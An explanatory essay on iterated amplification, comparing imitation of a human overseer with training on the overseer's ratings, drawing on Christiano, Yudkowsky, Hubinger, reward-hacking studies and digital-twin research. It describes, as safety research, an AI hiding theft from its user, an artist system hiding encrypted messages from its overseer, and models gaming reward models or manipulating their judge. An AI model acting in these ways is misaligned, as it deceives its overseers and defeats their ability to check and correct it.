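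Such a person would be much easier to copy. *Universality and security amplification* describes the simplest copy, a giant table of H's responses to questions. A table can match H exactly on every question it covers, and it has no intelligence that could turn against its builders. It also wouldn't go out of date as X improves, because everything H reads, including X's replies, must already be in the table. Filling the table by hand would be impractical, since a billion responses at 30 seconds each would take more than 4,000 working years. H' would have to learn from a sample and fill in the rest, but the questions would all be short and of familiar kinds.

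A system that copies only a small part of H's work loses some of what H can do. People who speak French can translate a French sentence without being able to explain how they do it. They need to read the sentence to use that knowledge, so a system that never shows anyone a whole sentence can't draw on it. After enough rounds, Christiano writes, the agent may have no knowledge of French and no better advice than to consult a dictionary.

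He would accept such losses if the restricted overseer stayed "universal", meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily smart. These copies might recover lost skills by learning from books or from people outside the system. He left open whether this was possible. If amplification works well at all, he gave about a 50% chance that it will rest on a simple core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance that it will rest on a messy core learned from humans.

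*Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano's essay, argues that the losses would extend well beyond translation. Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful to users and keeping them in control. To be corrigible, a person has to understand what the user means, have a sense of who the user is, and weigh the request against the user's other interests. People can't fully explain how they do this either. An overseer who reads only fragments would take requests too literally and often miss a sentence's second meaning.

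The system could study language and human wishes from outside sources, but according to the reply, this has two problems. First, the restricted overseers would contribute so little that it is unclear why the builders shouldn't apply machine learning to those sources directly. Second, if the system learns by asking people outside, it must show them either large pieces, which might corrupt them, or small ones, which again leave out what they know.

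In the discussion that followed, the reply's author gave the example of an AI told to make money that secretly hacks into the user's bank, unaware that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence and expected a competent agent to avoid it. In his view, an agent is incorrigible only if it works against correction, for example by hiding the theft because the user would have stopped it. He thought people could prevent such behavior even in a system that makes many ordinary mistakes. Another participant suspected that overseers who see more would be competent but not reliably well-intentioned, while tightly restricted ones would be well-intentioned but incompetent, and didn't know whether any level of restriction in between would be good enough in both respects.

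### Workers who live for one day

Asking less of each person makes H' easier to build, but more of the work then depends on how the pieces fit together. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky asks how any number of workers who each live for a single day could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Each worker starts with arithmetic and is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky chose this method because it has no everyday equivalent. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knows of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design.

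Yudkowsky could see the workers succeeding only by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understood, like an "immortal dog" trained to operate a computer. The reasoning would then happen in the program, and the workers' good intentions would not influence it, because none of them could tell whether it was using the method for good or evil. So even if the workers invented the method, he would not expect the result to be safe. Smaller steps make this worse, since each worker sees less of the whole.

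Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can together carry out a harmful plan. He said that amplification works only if the group can become more capable without this happening, and that the two of them probably disagreed about how far people can break thinking into parts. He suggested looking for simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. He expected to succeed at tasks that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization.

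Christiano had already posed a very similar puzzle in *Capability amplification* (2019), which he first posted in 2016. A group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for one day and has never come across calculus. It may be impossible for any of them to understand relativity in that time. The understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

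The same essay calls such limits obstructions and defines them in general terms. A policy is a rule for how an agent responds to what it observes. Amplifying a policy means using many copies of it, together with a person and any available tools, to produce a better one. An obstruction divides the policies under consideration into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one as good as any policy in the upper group. Builders who start with a policy in the lower group therefore cannot reach the upper group by repeating the process.

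Christiano constructs an example in which an obstruction certainly exists. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f, which turns any string of bits into a single bit. Someone reads out a string at one bit per second, and the person then gives the value of f. There is no other way to find that value. If every session lasts N seconds, copies of this person can give the value of f for strings of up to N bits, but not for a string of N + 1 bits, which is too long for a session. Because f is random, its values for shorter strings don't help, so adding more copies doesn't help either.

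Knowledge of French isn't random, but it is similar because people can use it only by taking in a whole sentence. Making the steps ever smaller is therefore a problem, because a shorter session is easier to imitate but lets the person use less of what they know.

How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is only random bits, lacking it does no harm. If f holds details of what people value, Christiano thinks an agent could manage without them for a while, since it is fairly easy to understand that people want to stay in control and don't want anything terrible to happen. The agent could learn the rest later. The problem is serious if f holds knowledge of how to make accurate predictions or act effectively, because a rival AI with that knowledge could outcompete one without it.

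The essay also explains why people can study amplification without any AI. If the builders start with an agent that does nothing and amplify it repeatedly, every version amounts to some arrangement, possibly enormous, of copies of H. So if no arrangement of people working in short sessions could write the textbook, amplification can't produce an agent that writes it either. In 2016 Christiano thought experiments with human teams were probably the most worthwhile kind to run.

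### People working in isolated pieces

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers took part in a relay to see how far people could get in very short sessions. They worked on Project Euler problems, which are mathematical puzzles that also require some programming. Each problem would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes working alone. In the relay, each player had ten minutes and then passed on notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The players started 40 problems and spent 48 hours on them in total, but solved only four.

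Reading was often the main difficulty. One player remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which doesn't require understanding the larger problem. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably in part because of an error in a single line of code. A player had to understand both the problem and the program to find it, and ten minutes was too short for that.

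The relay is weak evidence against iterated amplification. The players were new to this way of working and might have improved with practice, only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with people working alone. The players could also read the original problem and all the earlier notes, while the workers in an amplification tree would see only their own subquestions. Forty-one ten-minute turns add up to less than seven hours of work, whereas a tree with twenty levels of halving has more than a million episodes. But a larger tree would help with the faulty line only if somebody found a way to divide up the search for it.

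Ought (2020), a research nonprofit, tested a task that is easier to divide. It prepared short, structured arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. When the main claim had no argument beneath it, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With arguments one or two levels deep, they did better than chance across a range of settings, because they could pick out implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and warned that the experiment had methodological limits.

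The participants only had to check arguments, which seems much easier than inventing Hessian-free optimization or writing a textbook. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano argues that the gap between checking and creating is probably superficial, since a group that can evaluate arguments will find it much easier to create them. This depends on how reliable the group's checking is. If it tries many arguments and keeps the ones that pass, it will also keep any bad argument whose individual steps all look plausible, and it will find more of these as it tries more arguments.

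## The case for judging answers instead of copying them

People can often recognize good work that they couldn't have produced. A passenger who can't plan a bus network can still see that a proposed one doesn't stop at the hospital. Approval-based amplification relies on this ability. H, working with copies of X, rates the answers that X proposes, and X learns to propose answers that get high ratings. X therefore doesn't need to be able to reproduce what H would have written.

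In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano used the example of a robot to explain why this matters. A person stacks some blocks in about three seconds, but the pile collapses in 5% of trials. The robot is too clumsy to stack that fast. It can build the same tower in ten seconds, and it can also knock the pile over just as the person does. Failing is the only thing the robot can do exactly like the person, so by many natural measures its best imitation is to fail every time.

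KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. For a robot that always fails, it is only ln(1/0.05), or about 3, because the person fails 5% of the time. But anyone judging the results would prefer the slow tower.

Christiano concluded that an inexact copy is not guaranteed to do only what the person would do. In his game with Hugh and Arthur, the person being copied could learn to stack slowly, but Christiano thought the sensible fallback was to have the system maximize a score, such as a rater's score for each action.

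### Three ways to learn from H

Christiano compared three ways to train an agent with the help of a smarter overseer, H. In direct supervision, H rates what the agent does. In imitation, the agent learns to act like H. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers H's goal from H's behavior, and the agent trains to achieve that goal.

A program that infers goals from behavior can miss how a person ranks them. If someone always builds a tall, stable tower quickly, their behavior doesn't show whether the agent should prioritize height or stability when it can't manage both. H could answer questions about this, but the program would then need a model of how H's statements relate to H's goals. Christiano was more worried that if the program expresses the inferred goal as a function that scores the agent's behavior, that function is another judge whose mistakes the agent can exploit. He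 therefore thought direct supervision was more promising unless somebody found a way around this problem.

In 2017 Christiano described a bootstrapped training scheme based on direct supervision. It has the same rounds as iterated amplification, but the human, H, rates the next agent's work instead of producing answers for it to copy. H might have an hour to do this and consult the current agent thousands of times. Christiano gave the basic strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually producing agents that match the best of their kind and remain benign.

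### The two objectives side by side

Let p_θ(a|Q) be the probability that X gives answer a to question Q, where θ stands for X's adjustable parameters. Let P(a|Q) be the probability that the amplified system gives that answer, and r(Q,a) the rating the amplified system would give it. Imitative amplification tries to make J_I as large as possible, and approval-based amplification does the same with J_R:

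J_I(θ) = Σₐ P(a|Q) · log p_θ(a|Q)

J_R(θ) = Σₐ p_θ(a|Q) · r(Q,a)

Both sums run over all possible answers. J_I is highest when X gives each answer exactly as often as the amplified system does, and J_R is highest when X always gives the top-rated answer.

Training improves either objective by small changes to θ in the direction of its gradient, written ∇:

∇J_I = Σₐ P(a|Q) · ∇log p_θ(a|Q)

∇J_R = Σₐ p_θ(a|Q) · r(Q,a) · ∇log p_θ(a|Q)

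The formula for ∇J_R is called the policy gradient. Both formulas contain the term ∇log p_θ(a|Q), the change in the parameters that makes answer a more likely, so they differ only in how much weight each answer gets. Imitation weights an answer by how often the amplified system gives it, while approval weights it by how often X already gives it, multiplied by the rating. Imitation can therefore teach X an answer that X would almost never try, whereas approval can teach it only after X tries it. But approval can reward an answer that the amplified system would never give, like the robot's slow tower.

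A common variant of J_R adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied X's answers are. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives its solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to exp(r(Q,a)). If the rating r(Q,a) is log P(a|Q), the log of the probability that the amplified system would have given that answer, then X imitates the amplified system exactly, because exp(log P) is P. So imitation can be a special case of approval in which the judge rates answers by how likely the amplified system was to give them rather than by how good they are.

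William Saunders, a coauthor of the projects paper by Evans and colleagues, argued that the two objectives also coincide when the person being imitated searches for the best-rated answer. Suppose H responds to a request for a transit design by having copies of X rate every possible design, and then reports the winner, a\*. The amplified system gives a\* with probability 1, so the imitation gradient reduces to ∇log p_θ(a\*|Q). Training pushes X toward always answering a\*, which also maximizes J_R. With unlimited computing power and perfect learning, X gives the same answer under both methods, even if a\* won only because it fools the raters.

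Rohin Shah and another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that Saunders was really describing reinforcement learning. If H searches only a limited space, perhaps for safety, a true imitation should do the same. Saunders replied that imitation lets H search as widely as H likes. Someone could instruct H to limit the search, but they would have to work out what a safe search looks like and keep the system capable enough to be useful. So imitation avoids the dangers of maximizing ratings only to the extent that H avoids maximizing them.

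### What the ratings cost

A person can usually rate an answer faster than they can write one, but training on ratings needs more ratings than copying needs written answers. In experiments on summarizing text, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each prompt and ranked them. At that rate, the ten million questions in the earlier estimate would need 250 million ratings. Even at ten seconds each, the ratings would take nearly 350 working years, about four times as long as having H write one answer to every question with X's help.

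A reward model therefore has to learn from a sample of the ratings and predict the rest. Christiano said he would be happy if training needed one call to the judge for every 10,000 calls to the agent and each judgment cost 1,000 times as much as a call to the agent, though he hadn't measured either figure. At those ratios, judging would add 10% to the cost of training. With one real rating for every 10,000 answers, people would supply 25,000 ratings, which would take about 70 hours.

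The reward model now stands in for H, as H' does in imitative amplification. Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, considers an agent that has its own plans checked before it acts. A person considers several plans a second, so useful work by such agents would probably require billions or trillions of evaluations. No workforce could supply these, and a learned substitute for the supervisor may judge plans differently from the real one. Even a faithful substitute couldn't rate an idea the supervisor wouldn't understand, such as one about nanotechnology. Iterated amplification is supposed to help by using H's whole team as the judge, but Byrnes doesn't expect its algorithms to work very well.

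### When a verdict is easier to predict than an answer

This circularity is less severe if predicting H's ratings takes less ability than predicting H's answers. Swamy and colleagues use the example of a maze. A model can judge a route by recognizing whether it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to produce one it has to know which way to turn at every point.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme case by training a small language model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking such a trip is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard. The researchers used the probability the model assigned to each answer as its rating, so the same model could in principle write answers. On new networks, it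 rated a correct trip above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, yet it couldn't generate a single correct trip, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is possible because, as they also proved, a model can learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance is tiny at first, it can stay that way.

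Summaries are closer to the work people would want from X. Swamy and colleagues proved that using a reward model gains nothing under ideal conditions, because the reward model contains no information that wasn't already in the human preferences. But when they trained summarizers from the same starting model and the same preferences, the ones trained with a reward model did clearly better. Of the explanations they tested, the best supported was that a good judge of summaries is simpler, and so easier to learn, than a good writer of them. A reward model much smaller than the summarizer was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size.

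The advantage disappears when the answer is itself a judgment. If someone asks which of two transit designs is better, there are only two possible answers. H can't rate the answer "the first" without deciding whether the first design is better, so a model that predicts this rating has to predict H's own answer. Ratings help much more with a full timetable, for example, which X has to construct but a judge can check for missed connections. They help least with weighing cost against comfort, the part of H's work that H' already found hardest to copy.

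### Work that is easier to fake than to check

A judge also needs to notice what is wrong with an answer, and being smarter than the agent is not always enough. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels. Even if it is much less intelligent than the person who rates them, it can copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would see the copying at once, but the judge doesn't know which book to compare and might have to check them all.

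They give another example in which no amount of checking helps. One system draws pictures of cats, and an overseer has to make sure the pictures contain no secret messages to a third party. The artist can encrypt a message with the third party's public key and hide it in tiny color variations that should be random. The overseer also knows the public key, but only the third party has the private key needed to read the message. Without the private key, the overseer has no effective way to tell these pictures from innocent ones, even if it is more intelligent than the artist.

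Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the general condition. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and B(y) the reward the judge gives it. Maximizing B amounts to maximizing U only if the agent can't predict where the judge's estimate is wrong, even using everything it knows about how it made y. An agent that copied a novel doesn't meet this condition, because it can predict that the judge's estimate of the novel will be wrong.

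Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggested remedy of training the agent to hand over a report along with its work. For a novel, the report could list the books it borrows from. This works best when the agent has evidence that the work is good. An agent that fills in part of a Sudoku grid, for example, can prove to the judge that its entries fit a full solution by showing that solution. But an agent that makes pictures can't offer a similar proof that they hide nothing, and it loses reward if it admits to hiding something. The builders therefore have to reward the agent for revealing faults in its own work, and choose a form of report open enough to include faults they haven't thought of.

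Amplification may help with the novel, because H can give each copy of X a few books to compare it against. It can't help with the cat pictures, since the whole team lacks the private key. Training an imitator with a discriminator doesn't solve the problem either, since the discriminator has just as much trouble spotting a disguised copy.

### Hubinger's preference for imitation

Hubinger argues for imitation by asking what each method would produce if training worked perfectly. He calls a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that gets the best possible score is at least trying to do what people want. In imitative amplification, a model gets the best possible score by matching the enormous tree of consulting humans. He thinks there is a strong case that this tree is aligned, provided the humans follow instructions not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs.

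In approval-based amplification, H consults copies of X that have each learned to produce whatever earns the most approval from H and the copies below. The resulting tree alternates between people and systems trained to win their approval. If people can approve of answers that merely look good, X can exploit this at every level. Hubinger is skeptical that asking H to write an answer first, and then rate how closely X's answer matches it, would turn approval back into imitation, because H still reads X's answer before rating it and could change their mind.

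Hubinger's critics doubted that a tree of humans is as safe as it sounds. One pointed out that society is also made up of humans and often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. Another said that it is trivial to make the tree safe through instructions, for example by letting it answer only arithmetic questions, so a claim of safety means little unless it specifies how capable the tree is. Hubinger accepted this point and restated his view, saying that a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be too weak to compete than to be misaligned.

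Saunders agreed that imitation is probably safer for problems that people can break down without a search. He would use imitation as much as possible and approval only where necessary. He expected many problems to need approval, including finding better ways to split questions than the ones people use. He also thought builders could make approval safer by limiting what X may say, for instance to sentences from a library that people had written in advance.

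Hubinger's argument also concerns a perfect score, which he grants real training will never reach. He still expects an objective with a safe optimum to hold up better as models improve. But the robot with the blocks shows that a safe optimum may be little evidence of safety in a system that can't reach it. The robot would do well if it could copy the person exactly, but the closest it can get is to knock the tower over.

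### Persuading a judge without resembling one

Hubinger's worry about approval depends on whether AI systems can persuade people better than other people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. All the human persuaders in the table had a financial incentive to do well.

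| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had voted on which proposals to argue for and spent about eight hours on paid research. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The lead was estimated separately for each study.

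The AI was more persuasive because it wrote more, not because it matched anyone's style. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated this limited version 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. So the AI was more persuasive when it seemed less human, the opposite of what would happen if it had to imitate people to persuade them.

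The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against 12 for the slower version. Across the groups in the first two studies, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that a claim could persuade people whether or not it was true. If human ratings work the same way, X could raise its score by putting more claims in its answers, even if some were false.

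In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again after five to ten months. This fading is reassuring about lasting influence on voters but much less so about training, because a reward model learns from the rating a person gives at the time.

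These participants were forming opinions and had no assistants to check what they read. H would be looking for mistakes, with copies of X to help, so the study doesn't measure how often X could fool an amplified judge. It does suggest limiting the length of the answers H reads, although H would then miss information in good long answers.

### Training against a predicted verdict

X doesn't have to fool H if it can find answers that the reward model rates too highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model has three possible answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model gives each of the two better answers 49% of the time and the worst 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a score for an irrelevant feature.

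Suppose that only the worst answer has this feature, with a score of 1. The worst answer then gets the highest reward, 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the best answer and 0.36 for the middling one. Few people would notice this in a sample of ordinary answers, because the worst one is rare and the reward ranks the other two correctly. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger training. The average quality starts at 0.74. With λ = 0.1, it rises to 0.82, mostly because the best answer replaces the middling one. With λ = 0.02, the model gives the worst answer 86% of the time and average quality falls to 0.47.

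In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in larger models. The predicted reward kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, their "true" performance was the score of a fixed reward model standing in for people. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same problem across several training methods, and when a system merely picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

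An imperfect reward model doesn't always make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if a reward model rates every answer too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so picking the top-rated answer does no harm. The harm depends on whether training favors the answers that the reward model gets wrong.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small experiment in which training made a legal-reasoning model's answers longer, with more citations and jargon, and less likely to commit to a conclusion. On 84 cases held back from training, these surface features increased while accuracy fell. A score designed to detect this kind of failure also rose, because the model had learned to satisfy it too.

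Ratings work much better when the judge can check an answer exactly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned from examples how to write counterexamples to mathematical claims. It picked up the form but confidently produced objects that weren't counterexamples. Further training against a program that checks each answer corrected much of what the model got wrong after copying examples. Partial credit encouraged the model to offer a doubtful counterexample when it should have admitted that it had none, and the researchers concluded that rewarding only complete success kept its confidence more realistic. But iterated amplification is meant for questions that no such program can check.

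For those questions, the judge has to improve along with X. Wei Dai asked Saunders whether long training would eventually find an answer that exploits some weakness in the amplified judge. Saunders agreed that it could, and thought imitation had the same problem. He hoped the judge could use more computing power on each new answer as training went on, or reject anything doubtful, even if that meant losing some good answers. He said nobody had yet worked out either idea.

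In a version of Christiano's scheme that trains a single agent continuously, copies of X assist the judge, so X helps to determine its own ratings. X could learn to give advice that makes the judge reward manipulation, and those rewards would reinforce the advice. Christiano suggested that H should sometimes judge without X's help, or consult an older copy of X. But H alone may not understand the answer. An older copy is weaker than the agent it is helping to judge, so H would need more copies or more time to stay ahead of that agent.

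## The case that language models already supply the copy

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues thought that predicting H on a realistic task might require a high-quality language model. Companies now sell such models, which they built without iterated amplification. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, including text in which they break jobs into steps, ask for advice and summarize what they heard. If this training makes the model a good enough predictor of H, it can replace H in the first round, and the method no longer has to produce its own starting point. H would only need to supply enough transcripts to adjust the model.

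The position is plausible for the transit example. A current chatbot can list sensible questions to ask about two designs and combine the replies into a recommendation. But H might ask different questions or make a different recommendation.

### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a general predictor of human choices called Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments written out as text. The data covered about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play next. The model was trained to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions around them. Training took about five days on one graphics chip.

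They tested Centaur on participants who weren't in its training data. Before each choice, Centaur read what the participant had done so far in the session and gave a probability to each possible response. The score was the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual response, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

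These scores don't show how far Centaur is from exact imitation, because people aren't fully predictable. If someone picks between two machines by tossing a coin, even an exact copy scores 0.69.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole sessions alone, using its own earlier choices as the record. This test is harder and closer to what H' does, since H' has to continue from subquestions it wrote itself. In one slot-machine task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, with almost the same spread. In another task, the mix of strategies across Centaur's runs matched the mix across people.

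Centaur also beat the original Llama on tasks outside its training data, but its predictions were much weaker for logical reasoning. On questions based on the Law School Admission Test, it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of 19%, compared with Llama's 15%. If the questions had five options, as they normally do in the real test, a model could reach 20% by giving every option the same probability. H's work is more like answering these questions than playing slot machines.

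Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs the task instructions to predict people well. They used the four tasks on which it had done best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with a false one to press J every time, Centaur still predicted people better than the psychologists' models on all four. When they left only the sequence of past choices, it still did better than those models on two. They concluded that Centaur exploits superficial patterns, possibly including people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. But its predictions were better with the real instructions, and Liu and Ding didn't dismiss the general approach.

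The false instruction isn't an entirely fair test, because the record Centaur was given showed someone who didn't always press J, and a good predictor should follow the record. The result still gives reason to worry about H'. Suppose H nearly always asks about cost first and accepts the first reply. H' could learn that habit and score well on ordinary transcripts while making little use of the replies. It would then accept an absurd reply that H would have questioned.

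Science (2025) reported other critics' complaints that Centaur recalls more digits and reacts faster than any person could. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested the model themselves and also found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that simple changes to an experiment can make the model behave in wildly implausible ways. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

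Psychologists want a model that explains the mind, which H' doesn't have to do. But if H' has no human limits, it will sometimes act differently from H. A person who has forgotten an early subanswer may ask for it again or make a mistake. A model with perfect recall will do neither, so it won't reproduce H's decision, even if its own is better.

### Copies of particular people

Centaur's training data left out participants' ages, personalities and backgrounds. A "digital twin" is an attempt to copy one individual. A language model reads a long record of that person's answers and predicts how they would answer new questions.

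*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives early figures for twins based on interviews, which researchers tested on the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey. The twins matched participants' answers 83% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Adding survey answers raised this to 86%. The figure was only 66% on economic games, and a model given only demographic facts reached 74% on the survey.

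Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Their participants had already answered more than 500 questions, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, used those answers to simulate each person as a "digital twin". The researchers then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins, and compared their responses on 164 outcomes.

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
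|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answers and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is only 0.119 better than chance. The full record adds only 0.014 to the score GPT-4.1 gets with no information about the person.

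The correlation measures whether the twins with higher answers belong to the people with higher answers. The record helps more with this. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model given only the demographics might answer 3 for both. Given the full record, it might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still one point off for each.

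The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the model's generic answer than to that of the person they represented. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT, perhaps because Centaur's underlying model is weaker or because the questions had an unfamiliar format. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that on personality questionnaires, too, most models stayed close to the population's average or their own, though GPT-4 was a limited exception.

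H' exists to save human time, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human data twins could replace. It uses 12 behavioral experiments in which two groups of people see different versions of a question. In a framing experiment, changing the version shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But the correlation between how far a person and their twin departed from their group's average was 0.003, so the twins were almost no help in predicting who would respond unusually.

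The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, at which using the twins helps at most as much as adding about 7% more human participants, and in that experiment the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. Wang and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing someone's party should help. Newer models and richer information improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of human participants needed.

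Digital twins will probably improve, because some of their errors come from how the person's past answers are presented to the model. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which of those answers matter for which new questions. Giving GPT-5.4-nano this representation instead of the full transcript raised its share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

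A twin can also leave the questions it is less confident about to the person it models. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes one that answers only when its confidence is above 75%. It answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, which its developers call a high degree of accuracy. This is a natural design for H' too, but a predictor that passes half the questions to the human would save far less human work than H' did in the 2018 experiments.

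### Whether H' has to be anyone in particular

These results matter less if H' only has to answer as some sensible person would. The safety case for imitative amplification depends on a tree of humans, but it isn't obvious that they must all be the same person. If they can differ, a model that reproduced the spread of answers in a suitable population might be good enough.

For a group's average answer, the twins in the study by Peng and colleagues were about as accurate as a random sample of ten people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested the whole spread. They asked 45 language models to predict how people's answers to multiple-choice questions divide among the options, using 20 datasets on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices. If P is the true division, Q the model's prediction and U an even split, the score is essentially

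S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P,Q) / TVD(P,U))

where TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one division into the other. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train and 20% would do nothing. An even split is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 62% and 38% is off by 18, and scores 40.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did about that well, scoring 40.8. Ten of the 45 models did worse than an even split. All of them are now old, and scores rose steadily with model size, so newer models may do considerably better. Extra reasoning before answering didn't help.

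*SimBench* also bears on the objection that later training moves models away from human answers. After learning to predict text, most commercial models go through instruction tuning, which trains them to respond helpfully to requests. Hu and colleagues found that this tuning improved predictions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided. Large tuned models still did better overall than untuned ones. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, scored 27.6 with tuning and 13.3 without it. However, the researchers measured the two kinds of model differently, reading the untuned models' probabilities directly but asking the tuned models to state percentages.

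So the objection is correct for questions that divide people, which include much of what H has to decide. For example, people largely agree that a transit plan should serve the hospital, but they disagree about how much weight to give comfort.

A model that can give the right percentages doesn't necessarily answer in those proportions. It may estimate that 62% of people would divert the train and still answer "divert" every time it is asked to decide. For a multiple-choice question, builders can pick an answer at random, weighted by the model's percentages. This is harder when H' has to write a subquestion, because nobody can list all the subquestions a person might write.

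### Copying the manner without the knowledge

A convincing transcript isn't good evidence that H' has learned H's judgment. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, trained small models to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators had mainly learned to write confident, well-organized answers. Training on 100,000 varied examples of ChatGPT's output did not improve their accuracy on a test of factual questions.

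Training on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test greatly improved accuracy, and starting from a larger model helped more than adding broad examples. Both findings support using a language model as H'. The job of H' is narrow, H can supply examples of that job, and a current model probably knows more than H about most subjects. The models in this experiment were weak imitators of a stronger system, so a current model used as H' may not share their ignorance.

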